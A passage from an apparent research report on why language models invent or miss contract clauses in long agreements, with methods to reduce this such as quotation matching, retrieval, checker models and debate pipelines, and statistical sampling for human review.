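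This method raised Mistral's accuracy on mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7% when essays brought the input to 26,250 tokens. Part of the gain was unrelated to length, since the method also added 5.6 points when there were no essays to remove.

The method helped GPT-4o less on RULER, a standard long-context test in which the model must find the relevant documents itself. On the harder of two question sets, the method raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000. On the easier set, it did not improve accuracy at 128,000 tokens. The open models failed to copy the right documents on RULER and did worse with the method than without it.

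The method depends on the first step finding the right text, but when a question asks about a term the agreement lacks, there is no such text. A model that copied nothing could reasonably answer that the agreement chooses no governing law, but one that copied the arbitration clause would not have the rest of the agreement in the second step and might mistake New York for the governing law. Du and colleagues did not test such questions. Splitting a document into parts also shortens the input, but it changes what the model can conclude about whether a term is missing.

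### Why length can lead to invention

Most of Roig's models invented more terms when documents were longer. Difficulty finding clauses doesn't explain this by itself, because it would lead models to report more terms as absent. One possible reason is that failing to find a term is weaker evidence of its absence when the search is less reliable.

The table illustrates how likely a clause is to exist after a search has failed to find it. It uses the formula already given for missing clauses and assumes that 81% of contracts have a choice-of-law clause, as in CUAD's test split, and 3% have a most-favored-nation clause.

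| Share of existing clauses that the search misses | Chance that a choice-of-law clause exists | Chance that a most-favored-nation clause exists |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 15% | 39% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 63% | 1.2% |

The 15% row corresponds to how often models replied "not found" to the easiest questions about credit agreements. If a longer document raised the share of missed clauses from 5% to 40%, a choice-of-law clause that the model didn't find would no longer be probably absent but probably present. A model that has learned what contracts usually contain would then be more likely to supply the clause.

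The illustration leads to the testable prediction that invention should increase much more for common clauses than for rare ones as contracts get longer.

Longer documents also offer more text that a model can mistake for the missing clause. As another illustration, suppose each page has a 0.1% chance of containing a passage that the model wrongly takes for a choice of law. Over n pages, the chance of at least one such mistake is

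1 − 0.999^n,

which is 5% for 50 pages and 18% for 200. Most of Roig's models got worse more slowly than this between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, so the risk probably doesn't add up page by page in such a simple way.

GLM 4.6's results are consistent with the idea that models make up answers when they fail to find the information in the document. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, its accuracy on single-document questions fell from about 95% to 58%, while its fabrication rate rose from 7% to 70%. Such a sudden change also suggests that the model was close to the limit of the length it could handle.

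Other models showed the opposite pattern. Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer questions correctly at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, but it also fabricated less. When they fail to find an answer in the document, some models apparently invent one and others respond that it isn't there. A reviewer who knows only that accuracy falls with length can't tell which error to expect.

### Newer models and real contracts

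More recent models also typically handle less text well than their developers claim. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws this conclusion from tests of 46 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on natural documents of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens in law and other subjects. The gap was smaller for stronger models. Training a model for long inputs helped more than making it larger. Reasoning before answering mainly helped models trained to reason.

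The benchmark has 1,500 questions in English and Chinese, with 125 per language at each of six lengths. Five leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted the questions, and experts checked them. The same five models were also tested, and having drafted the questions could have raised or lowered their scores. Some tasks resemble contract review, such as finding contradictions or passages that violate a rule, but none of the 25 task descriptions includes recognizing that something is missing from a document.

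None of these studies includes a frontier model released in 2026. Such models may well handle 50,000 tokens better than the ones in Roig's tables, but their scores on other tasks don't show how often they invent a clause in a long agreement.

CUAD's test contracts vary widely in length, so researchers could use them to measure this effect. They could take the questions about terms a contract lacks, group them by contract length, and compare how often models wrongly say the term is present. Longer contracts differ from shorter ones in other ways, so a second test should add unrelated but realistic provisions to short contracts and leave the questions unchanged. If these errors increased with length in both tests, that would be good evidence that length itself leads models to invent contract terms.

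## Prompts and system designs that reduce invention

Most methods for reducing invention change the prompt or the software around the model, and a few change the model itself. Nearly all make another error more likely, usually omission.

### Questions that allow "not found"

For the supply agreement, a neutral alternative to "What is the governing law?" might be:

> Does this agreement contain a clause in which the parties choose its governing law? The seat of an arbitration, a party's place of incorporation and a promise to comply with applicable laws do not count. If the clause exists, copy it word for word and give its section number. If it does not, answer "No such clause found" and list the nearest related provisions separately.

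The first sentence leaves open whether the clause exists, and the second rules out the provisions the model is most likely to mistake for it. The last sentence lets the model say that it found no such clause, and mention the arbitration clause without presenting it as the answer.

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested this kind of permission on three small models. Each general-knowledge question came with five passages. In one condition, the passages ranked highly in a search but did not contain the answer. In another, Setiawan replaced the right answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one. Setiawan prompted the models to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information.

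The models answered at most 3% of the questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when a passage supported a wrong answer. When they did answer in the latter case, they repeated the planted error 63% of the time. Telling them to reason first about whether the passages were sufficient changed little.

The supply agreement falls between these two conditions. It doesn't specify a governing law, but a model that confuses the seat of an arbitration with the governing law would treat the arbitration clause as support for "New York". Permission to abstain should therefore work better in a contract without an arbitration clause. Setiawan's models also had to fill in a field with either "answer" or "abstain", so the option was explicit every time.

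In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, an instruction to abstain reduced hallucination from 30–50% to 0–6% in three older OpenAI models. It also caused two of the models to abstain unnecessarily on one question each, but only ten of the questions were answerable.

The LegalHalluLens prompt offered "not present" as an answer and included notes on what counts as each type of numeric clause, but this wording alone did not eliminate invention.

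Yadav and Gurugubelli argue that the models' learned expectations override these notes, citing the many content errors in numeric clauses. This evidence is weak because the notes mostly explain which clauses count, while the content errors occurred in clauses the models had correctly identified as present.

### Quotations that software can match

If the model has to copy the clause word for word, ordinary software can check the copy against the contract:

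1. Convert the contract and the quotation to the same format, ignoring line breaks, extra spaces and different styles of quotation mark.
2. Search the contract for the quotation as one unbroken string.
3. If the string is there, compare its section number with the one the model cited.
4. If either check fails, withhold the answer and ask again, or report that the answer has no support.

Suppose Section 14.2 of the supply agreement covers notices and Section 12.3 sets the seat of arbitration. The program would treat four possible answers as follows.

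| Answer | Quotation from the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware law, Section 14.2 | "The laws of the State of Delaware govern this Agreement." | Rejected, because the contract has no such sentence |
| Delaware law, Section 14.2 | "Notices under this Agreement must be in writing." | Accepted, although the sentence is irrelevant |
| New York law, Section 12.3 | "The seat of the arbitration is New York, New York." | Accepted, although the sentence chooses no governing law |
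| No such clause found | None | Nothing to check |

Exact matching catches invented wording but not a real clause that the model has misread. It also misses omissions, and distortions in which the model copies a liability cap accurately but leaves out an exception in another section.

The program could catch the third answer by requiring the quotation to include "govern" or "construe", neither of which appears in the sentence about the seat. But it would still accept "The Federal Arbitration Act governs this Section", so someone or something has to judge what the clause means.

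In scanned contracts, character recognition errors can make an accurate quotation fail an exact-match check. Allowing approximate matches solves this but lets some serious errors through. Dropping "not" from a 20-word sentence leaves 95% of its words unchanged, so a program that requires only 90% of the words to match would accept a quotation that reverses the clause's meaning.

A citation in the right format is much weaker evidence than a matched quotation. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (Shanivendra, 2026) describes a system for tax documents that requires a document and page reference for every paragraph. Software checks the format, and the system abstains if repeated attempts fail. All accepted answers had correctly formatted citations, but a human reviewer found that the cited text fully supported the claims in only 94.5% of cases. The reported rate of unsupported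 claims was 1.8%.

Those percentages correspond to 52 and 1 out of all 55 test questions, including some the system declined to answer. Shanivendra also reports no results for the same system without the citation rule, so the study cannot show how much the rule helped.

The system also abstains when the best passage is not similar enough to the question. This rule might not help with the supply agreement, because a question about governing law could be quite similar to the arbitration clause.

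*ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes a stricter design that answers questions about research papers using only copied passages. The paper's term for this, "hallucination-free", is accurate only for the wording, because the system can still copy irrelevant passages. For one of its trained extractors, only 65% of the selected words were in passages that annotators had marked as relevant. With the supply agreement, such a system could answer a question about governing law by quoting the arbitration clause.

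### Splitting the contract

Another approach is to split a long contract and ask about each part separately. If software cuts the supply agreement into 30 parts, each has about 1,700 tokens. A 130-token clause would then make up about 8% of its part, instead of 0.25% of the whole contract. This should reduce omissions, because the clause is easier to find in a shorter text.

But if the clause is absent, the model has to answer correctly 30 times. With a 1% chance of invention per part and independent errors, the chance of at least one invention is

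1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%.

To keep the total below 5%, the chance per part would have to be below about 0.17%. An average CUAD test contract lacks about 29 clause types. If the model had a 26% chance of inventing each one, it would invent about 7.5 clauses per contract, compared with about 3.4 at GPT-5.2's measured rate with the whole text.

In practice, some parts are riskier than others, but this makes little difference to the overall chance of an error if the average chance per part stays the same. If only three of the 30 parts could mislead the model, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one error would be 27%. It would be lower if errors tended to occur together in the same contracts.

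Splitting a document can also separate a rule from its exception. A second step could examine all the selected passages together, but it would miss any exception that the first step had not selected.

Asking one question per clause type is a separate choice. LegalHalluLens asked about all 41 types at once and ContractEval asked about one at a time, but their models and prompts also differed, so their results do not show which approach is better. Combining both methods for the supply agreement would take 30 × 41 = 1,230 requests.

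In *Legal AI Benchmarking*, Hron (2025), chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, says the company still splits long documents so that its CoCounsel assistant does not miss important information. Splitting may therefore reduce omissions, but Hron does not report whether it affects invention.

### How well retrieval finds contract clauses

Retrieval also shortens the input, but the model then depends on the search. *LegalBench-RAG* (2024) tests the search separately, using questions about CUAD contracts, non-disclosure agreements, merger agreements and privacy policies. In one configuration, the search found 32% of the marked text in CUAD contracts when it returned 8 passages and 75% when it returned 64. For merger agreements, 64 passages contained only 28% of the marked text.

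Splitting documents better helps systems find relevant text. In *StrucChunk*, Singh, Tripathi and Singh (2026) divided documents at section boundaries, added each section's place in the document to its text, and combined keyword search with search by meaning. On 776 of the benchmark's questions, 8 retrieved passages contained 48.2% of the text marked as relevant, compared with 23.6% for the best baseline. The researchers did not test whether the model's answers improved.

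Precision, the share of retrieved text that is relevant, looks even worse in these tests, partly because many questions have only one or two relevant passages. *AI-Voyager* (2026) calculates that if a search returns eight passages for each CUAD question, average precision cannot exceed 17.5%. Recall, the share of relevant text that is retrieved, is more useful for judging the risk of omission. Neither measure covers terms that are absent from a document, because every question in the benchmark has relevant text to find.

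A search across many contracts can also return passages from the wrong one. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 95% of the passages retrieved from a collection of 362 non-disclosure agreements came from the wrong document. These agreements often differ only in details such as names and dates. When a question named the company Evelozcity, for example, the search returned the heading of another company's agreement.

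Adding a summary of about 150 characters to every passage from a document roughly halved such mismatches across the benchmark. Summaries designed with legal experts to highlight the differences between contracts worked no better than generic ones.

If the user knows which contract they are asking about, a simpler solution is to search only that file. This stops the model from attributing terms from other contracts to that one, but the model can still misread a passage in the right contract.

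### When the retrieved text is not enough

Poor retrieval would do less harm if models abstained whenever they lacked the necessary text. *Sufficient Context* (2024) separated questions whose retrieved text was sufficient for an answer from those whose text was not. When the text was insufficient, models often hallucinated instead of abstaining. Receiving any text at all could also make models abstain less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% without retrieved text to 18.6% with it, while GPT-4o's fell only slightly, from 34.4% to 31.2%.

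A few passages can never show that a contract lacks a term. A careful system would say that it found no such clause in those passages, then check the whole contract before reporting the term as absent.

Retrieval saves less reading if the system falls back to the whole contract whenever the search finds no answer. Even with a perfect search, the system would have to read the whole contract for the 70% of CUAD test questions that have no marked answer.

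### Whole contract or retrieved passages

In independent tests, models did slightly better with the whole text than with retrieval when the text fit in the context window. In *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs* (2025), models correctly answered 56.3% of 13,628 questions from 12 general datasets with the full text and 49.0% with retrieval. But they answered almost 10% of the questions correctly only with retrieval.

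*Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) is a more relevant test, using credit card agreements and questions with numerical answers. Accuracy was 75.5% with the whole agreement and 72.9% with eight retrieved passages of up to 900 tokens each. After inspecting the errors, the researchers attributed the lower accuracy with retrieved passages mainly to missing or incomplete text.

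When some current models score lower with retrieved pages, nearly all the loss comes from retrieval missing pages they need. *VELD-QA* (2026) tested models on long visual documents, giving them either the right pages or the top three retrieved pages. With the retrieved pages, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost only 1.9 to 4.2 points when all the right pages were included, but 35 to 39 points when one was missing.

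Two older Gemini models did badly even with complete retrieval. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but reported the wrong value, an error that would count as a distortion in contract review.

Earlier research also found cases where retrieval worked better. In *U-NIAH* (2025), retrieval helped smaller models find facts in long texts, but its benefit for other models was less certain. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which retrieved passages gave better results than the full document when the passages were kept in their original order.

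Vendors disagree about whether retrieval or full text is better. Hron reports that full text generally beat retrieval for most of CoCounsel's document tasks, but gives no figures. *Inject or Navigate?*, by Hany, ElSheraey and colleagues (2026) at the legal software company Syntheia, compared the methods on six deal documents. Another language model, used as the judge, rated retrieval equal to full text on 16 of 18 questions and preferred full text on the other two, which both depended on several cross-referenced clauses. Retrieval used 17.3 times fewer input tokens.

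A tie means only that the judge considered the answers equally right or equally wrong. A researcher manually checked 15 verdicts from one run and found two that were probably wrong. The test also included two questions whose answers appeared in none of the documents, and the methods tied on both. Even if both methods correctly declined to answer each time, two questions are far too few to estimate how often either invents an answer.

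The cost argument for retrieval is weaker for a single contract. Hany and colleagues estimate that sending the full text is cheaper than retrieval if the full text is less than about ten times as long as the retrieved text, provided the user asks several questions in quick succession and the provider charges less for rereading the same text. Their retrieval method used about 9,400 input tokens per question, so sending the full text would be cheaper for documents under about 94,000 tokens. The supply agreement is well below that limit, at 51,000 tokens.

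These results support reading the whole supply agreement, as does the fact that a few passages cannot prove a clause is absent. The case is weaker for documents near the maximum length a model handles well, where splitting the text may find more clauses.

### A second model as checker

A checker can judge whether the arbitration clause chooses a governing law, which exact matching cannot do. The simplest design gives a second model the quoted clause, the surrounding section and the definition of a choice-of-law clause, then asks whether the quoted clause meets the definition. Because this input is short, the contract's length has little effect.

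Suppose a checker rejects 80% of invented clauses and wrongly rejects 5% of real ones. GPT-5.2 reported 3.4 invented clauses and 10.8 real ones per contract. The checker would leave 0.7 invented clauses and 10.3 real ones, reducing the invented share of reported clauses from 24% to 6% but raising the number of missed clauses from 1.4 to 1.9 per contract.

Checking a claim that a clause is absent is harder because the checker has to read the whole document. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) points out that a checker with a small context window may never receive the clause that settles the question. It describes a faster checker that can process 32,000 tokens, well short of the supply agreement's 51,000.

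Longer input also makes hallucination detectors less accurate. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five detection methods and found that asking a language model to judge the answer was competitive with the others. F1 fell by 0.09 to 0.23 for all five when the source was longer than 5,000 characters, about two pages.

Setiawan tested two checks that compare the answer a model gives from the passages with the answer it gives from memory. The first abstained when the two answers conflicted, which cut the share of misleading questions answered from 41.6% to 13.3% but also discarded many correct answers. The second used a language-inference model to check whether any passage contradicted the answer from memory. It kept more correct answers, but failed when the answer from memory contained the same error as the misleading passage.

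This kind of match is likely in the supply agreement, where both general expectations and the first page suggest Delaware. A checker should therefore judge the quoted clause itself and not count the model's unaided guess as confirmation.

### The LegalHalluLens debate pipeline

Yadav and Gurugubelli tested a more elaborate checker on the contracts themselves. Gemma 4 26B first looked for all the clause types, then reviewed its findings in six different roles. The last column of the table shows how the process should handle the running example.

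| Role | Task | Response to "Delaware law, Section 14.2" |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | Challenges the finding with questions written for that category of clause | Asks whether the contract states this or the model used outside knowledge |
| Supporter | Defends the finding using only exact quotations | Can quote "a Delaware corporation", but no choice of law |
| Re-extractor | Searches again, once, if the Skeptic says the model used the wrong clause | Finds no choice-of-law clause |
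| Arbiter | Resolves disagreements that remain after two rounds, usually keeping the original answer | Has no role if the others agree |
| Verifier | Searches the contract independently and checks the definition | Reports that no clause fits |
| Judge | Reads the full record and decides | Deletes the finding |

The rules make it harder to add a finding than to delete one. The Judge needs both the Verifier's confirmation and agreement in the debate to change "absent" to "present", but it can change "present" to "absent" whenever the Verifier has not confirmed the clause. Yadav and Gurugubelli chose these rules because invention was the larger problem in their earlier tests.

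They compared the results on 120 contracts before and after the debate. The invented share in the last row is calculated from their published counts and rates.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated detections | 524 | 287 |
| False-acceptance rate | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| False-rejection rate | 15.8% | 14.4% |
| Content errors in clauses that exist | 642 | 641 |
| Invented share of reported clauses | 29% | 18% |

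Fabricated detections fell by 45%, from about 4.4 to 2.4 per contract. Omissions also fell slightly, which is unusual for a measure against invention. But the number of content errors barely changed. Yadav and Gurugubelli think this is because the original search and the Skeptic relied on the same learned expectations, so the Skeptic could spot a missing clause more easily than a mistake in a real one.

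The process also introduced errors. It changed about 630 (12.8%) of the 4,920 decisions about whether a clause was present. Overall accuracy rose from 84.5% to 89.7%, a net gain of about 256 correct decisions, which implies that about 440 changes corrected an error and about 190 introduced one.

It is unclear how much the debate itself contributed. The Skeptic and Supporter agreed on 99.94% of the clauses, usually in the first round, so the Arbiter was almost never needed. Much of the benefit may have come from the Verifier's independent search, and running that search without the other roles would take less compute. Yadav and Gurugubelli did not test a simpler version.

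The size of the improvement may not carry over to other models or contracts. The researchers ran the process once, on a model chosen for its poor initial scores. They also designed the Skeptic's questions after studying errors on all 510 CUAD contracts, including these 120. Without a debate, GPT-5.2 had a false-acceptance rate of 10.7% and a false-rejection rate of 12.0% on the same 120 contracts.

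### Training for faithfulness to the source

Developers can also train a model to rely on the document. They can give it contracts with correct answers, including many examples of "no such clause", or reward it for preferring supported answers to unsupported ones. This could reduce invention without extra checks on each answer, but it can also make the model more or less likely to report a clause.

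*ACL-Verbatim* shows that trade-off in a system that copies passages from research papers. It compared a small extractor trained on artificial examples with Mistral Small, a general model not specifically trained for the task. Of the words the extractor selected, 65% were relevant, compared with 40% for Mistral Small in one configuration. But the extractor found only 45% of the relevant words, while Mistral Small found 56%.

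Training can also have the opposite effect. Demir's training made Qwen3 8B more likely to pick a holding when none was right. Developers therefore need to measure false acceptance and false rejection separately after training.

Useful training examples for contracts would pair an agreement with a copy that omits one clause and every reference to it. The right answer to a question about that clause would be its wording for the original and "No such clause found" for the copy, while the parties, the type of contract and the other terms stayed the same. A model that guessed from the seller's address or the usual terms of such agreements would get at least one of the two wrong.

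Using CUAD's blank labels as negative examples would be easier but riskier. If annotators overlooked a clause, training would reward the model for saying the clause is absent.

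## Checking the answers in a contract review

Even with good prompts and automated checks, some invented and missed clauses get through, so a person has to check the answers before a client relies on them. If the model answers "Delaware law, Section 14.2", a reviewer can open Section 14.2 and see within a minute that it deals with notices. Checking the answer "No choice-of-law clause" takes longer because the reviewer has to search the whole agreement.

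*From Process to Evidence* draws the same distinction for documents that lawyers file in court. A reviewer can check a fabricated citation or a misquoted source against the record. But nothing in a draft points to an authority it leaves out, so the reviewer has to redo the research to find the omission.

### "Clause found" and "no clause"

To check a "clause found" answer, the reviewer opens the cited document, confirms that it is the right one, and reads the passage to see whether it supports the answer. Software can confirm that a quotation matches the text, but a person still has to judge what the passage means.

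This catches most fabrications quickly. Distortions take longer to catch because the words that change a clause's meaning may be elsewhere in the contract. Mondaq, a site that republishes professional commentary, has an article on AI in due diligence that gives the example of a license that seems to assign intellectual property broadly. A definition three cross-references away limits the assignment to improvements made in the first contract year. So the reviewer also has to look up the defined terms and check for exceptions and amendments.

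To check an answer that the supply agreement has no governing-law clause, a reviewer could search for "govern", "construe" and "laws of", then read the general provisions, the arbitration clause and the definitions. The reviewer should also check for amendments, documents incorporated by reference, missing annexes, and scanned pages that a word search can't read.

A word search alone is not enough to find some clauses. For example, a change-of-control right may appear in the assignment clause, in a sentence that treats a merger as an assignment without using the words "change of control".

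### A checking procedure

A team that uses a model to review many contracts could check its answers as follows:

1. Confirm that the files are complete and readable, and group each contract with its amendments and side letters.
2. Rank the questions by the cost of a wrong answer, separately for invented and missed clauses.
3. Open the source for every finding that could affect the price, the terms or the decision to sign.
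4. Read a random sample of the contracts that the model reports as lacking each important clause.
5. Record every error by type, along with the clause, the kind of document, the model version and the prompt.

The ranking needs both directions because an invented clause and a missed one can do very different damage.

| Clause | If the model invents it | If the model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Change of control | The buyer asks for a consent it doesn't need | A major customer ends its contract after the sale |
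| Cap on liability | The client thinks its exposure has a limit | The client overestimates its exposure |
| Most favored nation | The client withholds discounts for no reason | The client breaches the clause by giving someone else a better price |

The team should concentrate on checking the "clause found" answers when the question is about a cap on the client's liability, but most of the risk comes from the "no clause" answers when it is about a change-of-control clause in an acquisition.

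The error record helps the team choose a remedy. Repeated misattributions suggest the system is searching too many files at once. If most omissions are in side letters, the team can read all the side letters. Frequent distortions in one type of clause suggest that a lawyer should read every clause of that type in full.

### Sampling 1,000 "no clause" answers

According to Mondaq's article, the data room for a mid-sized acquisition, where the seller puts documents for the buyer to inspect, can easily hold 1,500 documents. Suppose a model reviews 1,500 contracts and reports a change-of-control clause in 500 of them. The buyer's lawyers check all 500 findings. They then draw 300 of the other 1,000 contracts at random, read them in full, and find no missed clause.

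If the model had missed a clause in a share p of the 1,000 contracts, the chance of drawing 300 without a single miss would be about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%.

So at most about 10 of the 1,000 contracts contain a clause that the model missed, with 95% confidence. A shortcut for samples without errors is to divide 3 by the sample size. (A two-sided Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit, 1.3%.)

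The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the whole, but the lawyers have read 300 of the 1,000 contracts. The exact bound is therefore a little lower, at 8 missed clauses, all among the 700 unread contracts.

A sample with no missed clauses would be a good result for the model. If change-of-control clauses were as common as in CUAD's test split and the model had GPT-5.2's average error rates, it would miss about 44 clauses across roughly 1,030 "no clause" answers. A sample of 300 of those answers would then contain about 13 missed clauses.

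The bound rises quickly when the lawyers do find errors.

| Missed clauses in the sample of 300 | Best estimate for all 1,000 | 95% upper bound for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 16 |
| 2 | 7 | 21 |
| 5 | 17 | 35 |

If the missed clauses have a common cause, the lawyers can check every contract it might affect. They should then draw a new sample from the remaining contracts, because the old sample no longer tests the corrected review.

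An overall bound can hide a higher error rate in some types of contract. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 contracts are longer than 100 pages, where models are more likely to overlook a clause. A random sample of 300 would include about 15 of them. Even if the lawyers found no errors in those 15, the model could still have missed clauses in as many as 7 of the 50. It would be safer for the lawyers to read all 50 and sample the rest.

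The same problem arises when a team mixes clause types. If it spreads 300 checks evenly over CUAD's 41 types, each type gets about 7, and 7 checks without an error are compatible with a miss rate of 35%. The team can work more efficiently by choosing one set of contracts and looking for several important clauses in each.

### Elusion testing in electronic discovery

Lawyers already use this kind of sample in electronic discovery, where the parties to a lawsuit search their files for documents they must hand over. In an elusion test, a party reviews a random sample of the documents it does not plan to hand over, called the "null set", to estimate how many relevant documents the search missed. The share of relevant documents in the sample is the elusion rate. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* explains this measure and describes a case in which the court found such a test reasonable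 and proportionate.

A decision published by FindLaw describes a test in a dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL. Deal Genius reviewed 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in the null set and found two that it should have produced. The elusion rate was therefore 0.08%, which suggests that about 490 relevant documents were still in the null set, with a 95% upper bound of about 1,550.

The law firm Sidley, quoting a special master's decision, says a typical sample is 1,000 to 2,400 documents, calculated for 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II* argues against fixed sizes and calculates the size from the number of relevant documents already found, the size of the null set, the expected elusion rate, and the target recall.

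For contracts, let F be the number of clauses that the lawyers have confirmed, N the number of "no clause" answers, and R the target recall. If the sample turns up no errors, its size must be roughly

n ≈ 3 × R × N / [F × (1 − R)].

If the lawyers confirm 350 of the 500 reported change-of-control clauses, they would need to read about 163 of the 1,000 other contracts to show a recall of at least 95%.

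Rare clauses need much larger samples. At GPT-5.2's error rates, a search for most-favored-nation clauses in the same data room would find about 39 real ones, miss 5 and report 172 that don't exist, leaving 1,289 "no clause" answers. The formula gives a sample larger than that whole list. By an exact calculation, the lawyers would have to check about 810 of those contracts and find no errors, so they might as well read all 1,289.

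ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already classified. Invented clauses can cause this overestimate. If the team counted all 211 reported most-favored-nation clauses as real, it would calculate a recall of 211/216, or 98%. Only 39 of them are real, so the true figure is 39/44, or 89%. The team can avoid this error by opening every reported clause before calculating recall.

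"From Process to Evidence" argues that such statistics do not apply to generated documents, because each one is unique and checking it can take as much work as writing it. The statistics work in discovery because the documents form a fixed set, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is a rate. Asking the same yes-or-no question about 1,500 contracts meets the first two conditions. It may not meet the third, since a buyer could accept nine missed clauses in minor contracts but not one in the contract with the target's largest customer. The lawyers should therefore read the most valuable contracts in full, whatever the sample shows.

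### How accurately people review contracts

Checking a sample only works if the reviewers find what the model missed, and people miss a good deal. In a 2018 study by LawGeex, a vendor of review software, 20 US lawyers reviewed five non-disclosure agreements and were scored against answers by senior academic lawyers. They averaged 85%, according to Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers*, and the lowest individual score was 67%, according to Above the Law's *Study Confirms* (2018). LawGeex's software scored 94%, but it belongs to an earlier generation of technology, so that comparison is out of date.

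Vals AI published a larger comparison in February 2025. An outside company hired lawyers of average experience, who had two weeks and did not know they were part of a study. Working without AI, they scored 71.1% on extracting information from documents and 70.1% on answering questions about them. The best AI tools scored 75.1% on extraction and 94.8% on answering questions. Newer products have since replaced those versions.

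A lawyer could understand a clause and still lose points, because an extraction answer had to include both the exact text and its location. A language model scored each answer by comparing it with a list of required elements. Some questions came with documents of 100 to 900 pages.

The best evidence on people working with a model comes from court files, not contracts. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 66 law students. Each student reviewed 12 debt-collection cases, averaging about 55 pages, and decided whether each file met seven legal requirements. Most of the requirements depend on whether a particular fact or piece of evidence is in the file, so they are similar to questions about missing contract terms.

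One group worked alone, while the other saw recommendations from an assistant built on GPT-4.1, with quotations that software had located in the file. The results below are inferred from the published figures.

| Measure | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 88% | 94% |
| Failed requirements caught | 67 of 89 | 75 of 89 |
| Average time per requirement | 49 seconds | 37 seconds |

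The assistant alone averaged about 93%. People using it did about as well, and still missed 14 of the 89 failures. The unaided group missed a quarter of the failures. If the lawyers sampling the data room also overlooked a quarter of the clauses, the upper bound of 10 missed clauses would rise to about 13.

The students were new to the task, and the website marked any requirement they had not finished within ten minutes as satisfied. This may have lowered the score of the unaided group, which worked more slowly. But court staff have less time, about four minutes per case. The Los Angeles court had rejected none of the 92 requests for judgment in a sample, although Worledge and colleagues found defects in 6 that should have prevented judgment.

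No published trial appears to have measured how well practicing lawyers review contracts with a model released in 2026.

### Whether fluent answers reduce scrutiny

Mondaq's article claims that reviewers skim a polished AI memo but would examine every line of a junior lawyer's draft. This is plausible, but it is a practitioner's opinion with no measurements to support it.

Worledge and colleagues measured over-reliance by counting the cases in which students accepted a wrong recommendation from the assistant and unaided students had avoided the same mistake. This happened in a few cases for most requirements, but the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Their confidence rose by only 2.2 points out of 100, which could be due to chance.

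The trial did not vary how fluent or confident the recommendations sounded, so it cannot show whether tone reduces scrutiny. Every recommendation also came with passages to check, which made the design favorable. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations without such evidence led people to accept more wrong answers, while verifiable explanations led them to accept fewer. In one older experiment with 206 law students, AI highlighting of legal complaints cut working time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, but AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

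Worledge and colleagues suggest that assistants help most when checking an answer is faster than finding it. This is the case when the assistant reports finding a clause, but not when it reports that there is none. The results for two of the trial's requirements may reflect this difference. Students caught 12 of 19 failures to document the debtor's address with the assistant and 13 without it, and both groups caught 3 of 6 gaps in the chain of ownership. These numbers are too small to prove anything, and the assistant did help with other kinds of failure.

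Hiding the model's answer from whoever reads the sample of contracts the model marked "no clause" is a sensible precaution. Mixing in some contracts that do have the clause would stop the reader from expecting to find nothing.

Checking also uses up some of the time the model saves. Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, by a researcher who helped run a trial of legal AI, says that correcting AI-assisted work has often taken longer than doing the work directly, particularly for highly skilled lawyers. It also argues that newer evidence favors lawyers who use AI.

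### What professional duties require

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the association's model rules of conduct to generative AI. According to *From Process to Evidence*, lawyers should, under the opinion, maintain a reasonable understanding of a tool's capabilities and limitations and verify its output as much as the tool and the task require. They may verify less if earlier testing of the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". The association's opinions are advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules.

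The opinion gives no sample size or acceptable error rate. A record of errors by type could serve as the earlier testing the opinion describes, but only for similar work. Good results on three-page non-disclosure agreements would not justify lighter checks on an 80-page supply agreement, and a new model version would need fresh tests.

New York's conduct rules require lawyers to be competent, and an official comment extends this duty to the benefits and risks of the technology they use. Since June 1, 2026, the state's courts have also had an AI policy, Part 161. It includes a model rule, which judges may adopt, requiring anyone who uses AI for a filing to review the filing carefully and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated material. Part 161 covers court filings, so the general duty of competence applies instead when a lawyer reviews contracts for a private deal.

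In its 2026 guidelines, the New York State Bar Association tells lawyers to vet tools for reliability and accuracy, but acknowledges that independent benchmarks are not available. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority's code of conduct requires solicitors to provide a competent service, whether or not they use AI.

A written policy requiring lawyers to check AI output does not guarantee that they will. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in Mississippi, a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the lawyer's firm required independent verification of AI output. "From Process to Evidence" points out that the policy did not specify how much verification the tool and task needed.

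### Why court cases show so little about contract review

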